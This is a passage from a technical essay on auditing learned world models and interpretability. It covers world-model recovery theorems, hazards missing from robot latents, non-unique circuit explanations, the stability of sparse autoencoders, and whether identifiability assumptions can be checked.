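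### Auditing whichever model is strongest

Developers can audit any model whose latents they can record, including one that no identifiability theorem covers. Zhang used the same probes on a transformer and a diffusion model, and Mai and colleagues compared seven policies of several designs. Auditors don't need to assume anything about how the world generates data, because they measure the probe's accuracy on new scenes, though the result applies only to scenes like those in the test. An audit can also find concepts that nobody planned for. An engineer who reserves groups of latents for the cup and the knife may not think of steam, but a sparse autoencoder could find a feature that is active whenever the cup is steaming.

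The strongest agent might not have an explicit world model to audit. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent's behaviour still encodes one. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that always sees the full current state. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

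The proof recovers the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose that a certain push makes the cup hit the knife with probability 0.3. The auditor asks the agent to make the push ten times and achieve either "at most k collisions" or "more than k". Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals which it has chosen. With k = 2, "more than two" is likelier, at 62 per cent. With k = 3, "at most three" is likelier, at 65 per cent. A competent agent therefore switches at three, which gives an estimate of 3/10. In general, if p is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

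√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10. It shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals, so more capable agents yield more accurate models. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not encode any model. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

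This supports auditing in principle, but the recovered model isn't enough for a safety case. It is inferred from the agent's choices, so it doesn't identify which latent represents the knife, and the auditor has to supply the list of states. The error bound is also loose for rare events. If a collision has a probability of 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error of 0.007, seven times the true value.

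A robot with a camera doesn't meet the condition that states are fully observed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random. But different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so even a competent agent may be unable to determine the true ones (Nayebi, 2026, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*). *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on average at certain prediction tasks must remember the distinctions those tasks require; it need not remember a hazard that the tasks never test.

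### Hazards missing from the latents

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, October 2025) shows that hidden state can make a safety filter fail on a real robot. In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A safety filter, trained inside a world model, was supposed to take over when it predicted overheating. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

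Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, because the available images don't reveal whether the wax is already too hot. They used a probe to estimate how much each encoded image reduced uncertainty about overheating. The colour image reduced it by 22 per cent and the infrared image by 80 per cent. The colour probe was right 87 per cent of the time, largely because most moments were safe, so plain accuracy would have hidden much of the problem. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

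The second task had a *prediction gap*. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A probe of the colour images could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether rice had spilled, so the colour-only model would have passed an audit of the present state. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, that model predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once. For a hazard of this kind, an auditor has to test the forecasts made while there is still time to stop.

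Better probes can't close either gap. If Y is the hazard, x the full history of observations and r any way of reading the latents, then

I(Y; r(ẑ)) ≤ I(Y; ẑ) ≤ I(Y; x),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and it applies equally to probes, sparse autoencoders and methods not yet invented. The missing information also limits what any controller can achieve. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses cases in which one history of observations fits several states that have no best action in common, as with the full and empty bottles. Some loss of performance is then unavoidable.

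The encoder can lose information that the sensors captured. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a world model that learns from pixels, forecasts kept the overall scene but did not fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper. Tan and colleagues found a larger loss in recordings of a real robot. They could read the current contact force from an untrained encoder with an R² of 0.91. After they trained the encoder to predict only visual representations, the R² fell below zero, although the force was still among its inputs. When they also trained it to predict force and the gripper's pose, the R² was 0.88.

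Kim and colleagues used a similar remedy for the wax. They trained a model to predict both infrared and colour images, but gave it only colour images as input. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The latents still contained little information about the current temperature, so the filter acted earlier than the one with an infrared camera, and at less consistent temperatures. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when it becomes necessary. For the rice, they made the robot stop at a lower predicted risk. Both robots then spilled from a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials, but the colour-only robot also did not tip an empty bottle in 82 per cent of trials, against 40 per cent for the robot with touch.

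### Whether training-time design avoids these gaps

Most identifiability theorems, including LeJEPA's, assume that the observation function is invertible, meaning that different states always produce different observations. If wax looks the same at 70 °C and 74 °C, that assumption fails, and no training objective will let an encoder distinguish the two temperatures from the image.

An engineer could try to keep the theorem applicable by counting only visible quantities as true latents. This works if the hidden quantity doesn't affect how the visible ones change, but the rice does affect them. While the bottle is upright, the next image is predictable, but once it tilts, the next image depends on whether the bottle is full. The unpredictable part of the change therefore depends on the current tilt, whereas LeJEPA's theorem requires noise that is independent of the current state.

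A longer history sometimes restores invertibility. A single frame doesn't show velocity, and when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave two world models only one frame, the error in reading velocity was about 130 per cent of the error with shuffled labels. With three frames it fell to 10 or 11 per cent. But extra frames can't reveal the contents of an opaque bottle if nothing in the frames depends on those contents.

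Even an invertible observation function doesn't guarantee success in practice. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced CartPole's images with its true state, scrambled by up to three invertible layers. LeWorldModel, which uses the same Gaussian penalty as LeJEPA, solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. CartPole's linked positions and velocities don't satisfy LeJEPA's other assumptions, so the failures don't contradict the theorem.

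Training-time design therefore has the same blind spots as an audit when the sensors miss a hazard, but it lets engineers act on the problem earlier. Because the theorem requires invertibility, they have to ask before training which hazards the sensors record, and they can add an infrared camera or make temperature a prediction target. An auditor can measure the gap in a finished model, but only with temperature labels, which require a sensor the robot may not have.

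## Why several incompatible explanations can pass the same audit

Two contradictory explanations can both pass every test, even when the latents contain everything an auditor needs. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in small networks and language models, using the same kinds of tests that auditors apply to world models.

Identifiability concerns whether the data determine a model's latents, and the impossibility results show that without extra assumptions they don't. Whether only one explanation fits a finished model is a separate question. Even if an encoder recovers the positions of the cup and the knife exactly, the predictor could use any of several methods to compute whether they will collide, and auditors could disagree about which one it uses. Conversely, an auditor might correctly describe how one model mixes the two positions, although the next training run would mix them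 differently.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the second question with a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

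In one search, Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label every neuron with a logic gate. A labelling is valid if a threshold on each neuron's activation always gives its gate's correct output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

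The other search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. A mapping passed if interchange interventions on those neurons changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect minimal mappings between the algorithms and the network, including some for each algorithm.

### Two explanations of the same circuit

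Méloux and colleagues also list the 24 valid labellings of a single circuit from another XOR network. Two of them describe the same algorithm but differ in which neuron computes which gate. The algorithm computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, then outputs 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | If neuron 1 is NAND and neuron 2 is NOR | If neuron 1 is NOR and neuron 2 is NAND | Output |
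|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| One | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels of activation, but a logic gate has only two values, so the auditor has to choose where to divide the levels. A low threshold makes the neuron a NAND gate and a high one makes it a NOR gate. Either neuron can therefore be interpreted as either gate, and an operator who wants to force the NAND step to 0 would intervene on a different neuron depending on which explanation they used.

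Other labellings of this circuit change the algorithm itself. In one, the output neuron reverses a second-layer neuron P, which is 1 when the inputs match. In another, the output is 1 only if P is 0 and a neighbouring neuron Q is 1, where Q is 0 only when both inputs are 1. These rules disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces, so we can't tell them apart by running the network on its normal inputs.

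Interventions narrow the choice of explanation. In the same network, the circuit search found 114,230 labellings across 59 circuits, while only 12 mappings passed the interchange test. These counts are not directly comparable because the two searches covered different kinds of explanation. But all 12 mappings put "both inputs are 1", or its opposite, in the same neuron, while the labellings had not settled which neuron represents it. The mappings still left two candidate neurons for "at least one input is 1".

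Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network does have a single underlying explanation. They judge an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its intermediate steps match the model's activations at every layer, not by its outputs alone. An account that gives each neuron three levels would therefore be more faithful than either of the two-valued labellings in the table. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from using logic gates to describe graded quantities. However, the standard also favours more detailed explanations, and the most faithful one may be nearly as complicated as the network.

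### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit labelling. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

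When networks of a fixed size learned more logic gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations for each gate fell, probably because the networks had less spare capacity. Adding a fifth and sixth gate made no significant difference. Training on noisy inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of labellings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may be misleading, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They ran a partial test on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers had 128 neurons each, too many for an exhaustive search, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the early layers could connect to any of these, so the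 whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

This is evidence that the problem persists in a larger network, but weaker evidence that it gets worse. The researchers could count the circuits only because they had made the last layers tiny, and the task was still a choice between two digits. A world model's much larger size should increase the number of explanations, but having to predict many things at once may reduce it.

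### When an explanation only has to work

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This reply has already come up in a dispute over causal-alignment tests. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanation still predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it.

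The pragmatic reply is convincing for a monitor that runs under the conditions auditors tested. If two readings of the latents always give the same warning about the knife, the operator can use either. The reply is less convincing for rare hazards, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others. The two rules for P and Q would give different answers if an edit or an unfamiliar input set both to 0. An auditor who relies on this reply therefore has to state the conditions under which the explanation was shown to work, and test it again before using it under any others.

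### Sparse autoencoders that learn different features

Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure how closely the features match with a version of the MCC that compares their directions by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the two sets of features are the same except possibly for their order, sign and scale.

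Earlier research had found overlaps as low as 30 per cent for standard sparse autoencoders. Song and colleagues reached about 0.80 on a small language model, Pythia-160M, with autoencoders that use the TopK rule. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so ordinary practice may do worse. Agreement also depended on how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens of text | Number of features | Average similarity between runs |
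|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

If the same pattern holds in world models, the features that represent rare hazards will be among the least stable. Less similar pairs of features also differ more in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model compare automatically written descriptions of the paired features, and it rated their similarity of meaning at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

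Song and colleagues argue that the instability is avoidable. They adapt a theorem about data in which each example combines at most k entries from a dictionary. If different combinations always give different results, and the examples are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to order and scale. This helps explain why TopK, which enforces such a limit, gives more consistent results. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, TopK recovered them with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder.

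The theorem gives no practical guarantee for a large dictionary. For d features with k active at a time, its proof uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With the 16,384 features used on Pythia and only two active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion examples, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the synthetic test succeeded with 50,000 examples when the formula gives 940,800.

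Auditors also don't know how many features to look for. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder twice as many dictionary entries as there were true features. It still recovered the true features with a score of 0.95. But agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several entries could represent the same feature and different runs used different entries.

### Good scores from partly random features

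Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since every run could make the same mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none.

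Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In some baselines, every dictionary direction was random and stayed fixed. In others, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The baselines came close to the fully trained autoencoders on the usual tests. The baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90 on how well a language model could describe their features. On detecting a concept such as sentiment from the features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan in a model's output while keeping French as the language spoken there, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests is not enough to show that an autoencoder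 has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders.

The editing and reconstruction results are less dramatic than they look, because the best baselines were not very random. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that point, so it can still learn a lot. With the directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In a similar comparison, the share of variance explained fell from 85 to 58 per cent. These two tests can therefore detect fully random directions, but they are much worse at distinguishing a well-trained dictionary from one that training has only partly adjusted. The concept-detection test failed to detect even fully random directions. At one setting, an autoencoder with completely fixed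 directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

An autoencoder can also fail when familiar concepts appear together for the first time. A kitchen log might show hands near steaming cups and hands near knives, but never a steaming cup near a knife. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic activations that stored more concepts than they had dimensions (superposition). They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and tested on those.

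Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that the task was solvable with sparse coding, which solves a new optimisation problem for each input to find the few dictionary entries that best explain it. With the true dictionary, sparse coding detected a concept in new combinations with about 97 per cent accuracy, even when there were 10,000 concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed encoder and have to learn the dictionary, had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

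To find the cause, the researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This made little difference, so the main fault was in the dictionary. They distinguish between identifying the dictionary and identifying which features are active when the dictionary is already known. Sparsity can be enough to identify the active features in that case, but identifying the dictionary can still fail.

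An older method that alternates between sparse coding and updating the dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts. Its accuracy on new combinations was 92 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. At 10,000 concepts, however, its match with the true latents fell to an MCC of about 0.3. The method also did slightly better than sparse autoencoders in tests on two real language models, but those tests withheld no combinations of concepts, so they don't show whether it would handle new ones.

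Designing variables into a model during training can avoid superposition for those variables. LeJEPA's theorem assumes one output for each true latent, so if its conditions hold, an auditor has to find a rotation rather than a dictionary of features.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Causal-alignment tests look stricter than reconstruction scores because they change the model's internal state and check what happens. But the result depends on how the auditor is allowed to translate that state into the steps of an algorithm. Distributed Alignment Search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it, under these conditions:

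- the possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.

The proof works because each layer keeps all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can therefore in effect recover the input, itself compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and then select a state that makes the network produce that output.

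Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, a simple algorithm for this task aligned perfectly with language models that had random weights and could not perform the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained.

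The nonlinear map passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from its training data. Auditors can therefore catch some false alignments by testing on new kinds of input, but ordinary held-out examples are not enough.

Philosophers have long debated a similar question: what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle against simple accounts. Many assumed that stricter causal requirements would answer these arguments. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that interventions alone are not enough, and that the auditor must also restrict the map.

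Auditors usually allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. An identifiability theorem can provide one for a world model's encoder. If training recovers the true latents up to a rotation, the auditor has a reason to allow only rotations. The audit then depends on the theorem's assumptions, and it still has to establish how the predictor uses those latents.

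### Preferring the simplest causal model

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) restore uniqueness using causal minimality, the principle of preferring the simplest causal model that explains the data. They apply it to image generators, arranging the concepts in levels so that, for example, wheels and a frame combine to form a bicycle. They prove that every concept can be identified, up to the order of the concepts and an invertible stretching of each one, provided that a competing model has no more links between concepts than the true one.

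The proof also requires that the image preserve all the information about the concepts, that their distributions be smooth, and that changes in a higher-level concept affect its parts in enough different ways. Each lower-level concept must also contribute to some group of higher-level concepts that have nothing else in common. Zheng, Ng and Zhang placed a similar condition on observed variables. If knights and horses always appear together, for instance, the model will learn them as one concept.

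Kong and colleagues tested the idea on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders on three stages of image generation and used a causal-discovery algorithm to link the resulting features. Changing a "full face" feature altered a cat's whole face, while changing an "eye" feature altered only its eyes. On one set of prompts designed to produce nude images, suppressing the relevant features cut the nudity detection rate from 98.7 to 0.7 per cent.

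These results show that the features are useful for control, which meets the pragmatic reply's standard, but not that they are unique. The autoencoders only approximate the theorem's constraint, because they limit the number of features active at once rather than the number of links between concepts. The theorem also concerns which concepts the data determine, so it doesn't show that a generator trained without that constraint has only one valid explanation.

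Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations remained even when they chose the sparsest circuit. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their finding is compatible with the theorem, because XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little of the variation that the proof requires. Preferring simple explanations can identify the right one only if the data are varied enough to rule out the simple alternatives.

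## Whether a guarantee's assumptions can be checked

An auditor can use an identifiability theorem to decide which explanations to allow, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold for the robot's world. Engineers can test some of these assumptions on data they already have, but others concern the true latents, which nobody observes.

| Assumption | What recorded data can show | What remains open |
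|---|---|---|
| Training came close to its optimum | The loss, and how nearly Gaussian the outputs are | The lowest possible loss, which depends on the true latents' correlation over time |
| Actions varied enough | How much the actions vary once the state is known | Whether the learned state left something out |
| The encoder has the right number of outputs | The point at which extra outputs stop filling up | Whether this works outside small synthetic worlds |
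| The world is stationary | Whether the images changed during recording | Whether the world or the camera changed, and what happens later |
| The true latents are Gaussian | Some evidence against it | Whether it is true |
| The images contain the whole state | Very little | Almost everything, without another sensor or labels |

### Tests on data that engineers already have

Training quality is the easiest of these to measure. When Klindt and colleagues pooled their successful runs, the alignment loss was the best single predictor of how well an encoder recovered the latents. Gaussian outputs were much weaker evidence. The runs that failed because the penalty for non-Gaussian outputs was too heavy had outputs with almost exactly the right covariance. This penalty also never falls to zero. It is about 1.04 on true Gaussian samples, and successful runs with 16 or more latents settled between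 1.8 and 2.0.

To calculate the excess loss, however, an engineer needs ρ, the true latents' correlation from one frame to the next. Researchers set ρ in a simulation, but with a video of a kitchen, an engineer can only estimate it from the learned latents. The skewed latent in the earlier worked example had a correlation of 0.882 when ρ was 0.9. An engineer who took 0.882 as ρ would have calculated an excess loss of zero. Repeated training helps, because a run that reaches a higher correlation proves that the earlier one fell short.

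Engineers can also estimate the action-variation margin of Zhang and colleagues, since the robot logs its own actions. They train a model to predict each action from the learned latents, then find the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the model's errors on new data. If the robot pushes the cup with a = −0.5z plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, a good model predicts everything except the noise, and the estimate is 0.01. A poor model, or an encoder that has lost part of the state, makes the errors larger, so the estimate is an upper limit on the true margin.

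This makes theorems that rely on actions attractive. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that a JEPA can recover each latent up to order and stretching without assuming that the latents are Gaussian. The theorem requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects for d latents, so the cup and the knife need five. Pushing objects to different places may not be enough, because the condition compares both the first and second derivatives of each latent's log density across actions. With Gaussian noise, the second derivative is −1/σ², so if every action leaves the noise level σ unchanged, half of the required differences are zero and the condition fails. Engineers can check for this problem by comparing the size of forecast errors after each action. Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest that their method tolerates moderate violations, but the theorem still requires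 an invertible observation function.

### Counting the latents

When a LeJEPA encoder has M outputs for N latents and M is too small, Klindt and colleagues found that R² is close to M/N. To find N without labels, they calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix. Four uncorrelated outputs with variance one give 4²/4 = 4. If a fifth output stays constant, the ratio is still 4, which suggests that the world has four latents.

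They tested this method in a world with eight latents and in another with two latents scrambled by a fast twist. In both, the ratio equalled the number of outputs until the encoder had more outputs than there were latents, and then fell below it. But in the twisted world, the extra outputs encoded nonlinear functions of the two latents, and the ratio kept rising to about 4. An engineer who relied on the ratio from one large encoder would have counted about four latents instead of two. In the other world, some encoders with 32 or 64 outputs lost one of the eight latents. The method therefore works best when engineers add outputs one at a time and stop when the ratio first falls below the number of outputs.

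No theorem guarantees that shortfall. More uncorrelated nonlinear functions are always available, so training that enforced the covariance constraint exactly could fill any number of outputs. The ratio probably fell because the Gaussian penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so leaving an output partly empty added less to the loss than filling it with something hard to predict.

A related condition, that no latent changes much faster than the others, is difficult to check for a different reason. The latent that breaks it may be missing from the learned model. In the earlier example, the model learned the square of the cup's position instead of the knife's position. An engineer who measured the learned latents would find correlations of 0.9 and 0.81, but not the knife's correlation of 0.5, which breaks the condition.

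The "true number" of latents can also depend on how people describe the system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor in a circuit, where temperature, resistance, current and voltage can each be measured. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder with two outputs could therefore keep all the information, but the data don't determine which two quantities it should use. If voltage isn't one of them, someone who wants to limit it would have to work it out from the others.

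Stationarity is easier to test, since engineers can compare images from different weeks. The images change if the cup's usual place changes, but they also change if someone knocks the camera, which alters the observation function instead of the latents. A recording that was stationary for a year is only indirect evidence about the following year.

### What images cannot settle

Klindt and colleagues concede that whether real latents are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone". For example, suppose that one learned latent, y, is Gaussian and changes over time exactly as the theorem assumes. The cup's position could be y, or it could be y³, with an observation function that begins by taking the cube root. Both cases produce the same videos with the same probabilities, but in the second the position is not Gaussian, and a linear probe of y explains only 60 per cent of its variation.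 A few ruler measurements of the cup's position would distinguish the two cases, which is impossible with any number of unlabelled images.

Images can still provide evidence against a Gaussian world. If training constrains only variances and covariances, the best encoder in a Gaussian world has Gaussian outputs anyway. Lopsided outputs would therefore mean either that training did not find the best encoder or that the world is not Gaussian. SIGReg hides much of this evidence because it pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution whether or not the world is Gaussian.

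Klindt and colleagues defend the assumption of Gaussian latents by noting that classical ICA also relies on an assumption nobody can confirm, that its latents are non-Gaussian. They also appeal to maximum entropy and the central limit theorem. Maximum entropy is a reasonable way to choose a distribution when only the mean and variance are known, but an engineer modelling a knife's position also knows that the knife is usually in one of a few places. The central limit theorem is more persuasive for a quantity such as the brightness of a room, which is the sum of many small influences, than for the position of one object.

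Finally, they argue that the approximate theorem "does not need" these justifications because recovery degrades gracefully. But that theorem also assumes a Gaussian world. It bounds the error of an imperfectly trained encoder in such a world, and gives no guarantee if the world isn't Gaussian, even when the encoder is well trained.

The bound can then be badly wrong. Suppose that the knife is always on a rack or on a chopping board, and that it also moves slightly within each place. The choice of place accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in its position and has a correlation over time of 0.99. The small movements account for the other 10 per cent and have a correlation of 0.5. (The jumps between places also violate the assumption of additive noise.)

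1. The position's correlation over time is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, so the theorem's formula gives a minimum loss of 2 × (1 − 0.941) = 0.118.
2. An encoder that records only "rack" or "board", as −1 or 1, has a correlation of 0.99 and a loss of 0.02.
3. This is below the supposed minimum. There is no excess loss, the variance is exactly one, and the formula gives an error of zero.
4. The actual error is 2 − 2√0.9, or about 0.10, and the encoder has lost every movement on the board.

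The same thing can happen in other non-Gaussian worlds. An encoder could output the true latents, so the best encoder predicts at least as well as one that does. Successful training therefore brings the calculated excess loss to zero or below, even if the encoder has distorted the latents.

The evidence that recovery degrades gracefully outside Gaussian worlds is therefore experimental, and it is mixed. SIGReg tolerated a wide range of distributions in two dimensions but did poorly on the simulated Reacher arm. Klindt and colleagues measured how far the changes in the arm's joint angles were from Gaussian. For frames one or two steps apart, the measure was hundreds of times higher than for true Gaussian samples. At 8 and 16 steps, where recovery was best, it was only a few times higher. Engineers could use this measure to choose the gap between frames, but they would need the true angles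 to calculate it.

It is just as hard to tell from the images alone whether they contain the whole state. If bottles that look identical spill in half of the trials, the log is consistent with some bottles being full and with spilling being random. The researchers who tested opaque bottles of rice could distinguish the two because they had filled the bottles themselves.

### Scores that reward the wrong encoder

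Researchers usually support a new theorem with scores from simulations. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found that 25 used the MCC and nine used R². They then tested these scores on encoders they had built by hand, so they knew exactly what each encoder had recovered.

Correlated latents can produce a false positive. Consider an encoder that mixes the cup and the knife:

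y1 = z1 + ½z2 and y2 = ½z1 + z2.

If c is the correlation between the two positions, a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives

MCC = (1 + c/2) / √(1.25 + c).

The MCC is 0.89 when the positions are independent. It rises to 0.99 at c = 0.9 and approaches 1 as c approaches 1, although the encoder hasn't changed. Raising y1 by one unit while holding y2 fixed still moves the cup 1.33 units to the right and the knife 0.67 units to the left. An MCC of 0.99 would therefore make this encoder appear to separate the two positions almost perfectly.

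The MCC can also give a false negative. If an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the two outputs together determine the angle, but the MCC matches each true latent with only one output. In tests where no information was missing, the MCC was about 0.85 with two outputs per latent and about 0.65 with ten.

DCI-D measures whether each learned latent helps to predict only one true latent. An encoder that had lost nine of ten latents still got a perfect DCI-D score, because the lost latents had no weight in the average. R² was the most reliable score for correlated latents, though it does not detect linear mixing. Small samples can also inflate MCC. When there were half as many learned latents as samples, pure noise scored 0.83, far above the 0.48 given by the researchers' approximation. They recommend always reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size. They did not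 test trained encoders, so it is unclear how many published results are affected.

### A test with light and polarisers

Another weakness of simulations is that researchers often generate the data to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers in between. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the apparatus, lists 41 numerical and categorical variables, of which experimenters can set 32. Gamella, Bing and Runge treated five of these as the true latents: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers.

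The images are simple enough that a small neural network can imitate them convincingly. Gamella and colleagues also trained a supervised model, which reliably recovered all five settings from new images. This is good evidence that the images contain the whole state, but getting it required labels. They later edited their paper to clarify this point, so the question needed some care even for an apparatus with five known inputs.

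They tested three methods on the real data and on a noiseless simulation of the tunnel:

- A contrastive method received 60,000 images, including a separate batch for an intervention on each setting. Its MCC was 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones.
- A multiview method compared the images with readings from other sensors. It recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, and did no better in the simulation.
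- CITRIS, which uses sequences and information about which setting changed at each step, failed on both kinds of data. The R² between its latents and the settings they were supposed to match averaged 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

Noise probably caused the contrastive method's failure. The method's implementation assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but the light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds noise, and the polarisers change the strength of both effects. The other two methods failed even without noise, so a violated assumption can't be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for better training settings and got help from the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out problems with the networks' design or the amount of data.

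The multiview result is an especially clear case where checking a theorem's assumptions would not have predicted which variables the method recovered. The method recovered the colours by comparing the images with readings from light sensors, although these sensors sometimes gave similar readings for different colours, which violates the theorem's assumptions. It failed to recover the angles, even though the angle sensors satisfied the assumptions almost perfectly. The image encoder had not learned to extract the angles, but a supervised network with the same architecture could.

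The experimenters chose how the five settings depended on each other, so the test provides no evidence about whether real causes follow the assumed patterns. The test also predates LeJEPA, which might cope better with the noise because noise that is new in every frame doesn't help match one frame with the next. But LeJEPA's theorem, too, assumes a noiseless observation function.

### How much auditing a guarantee needs

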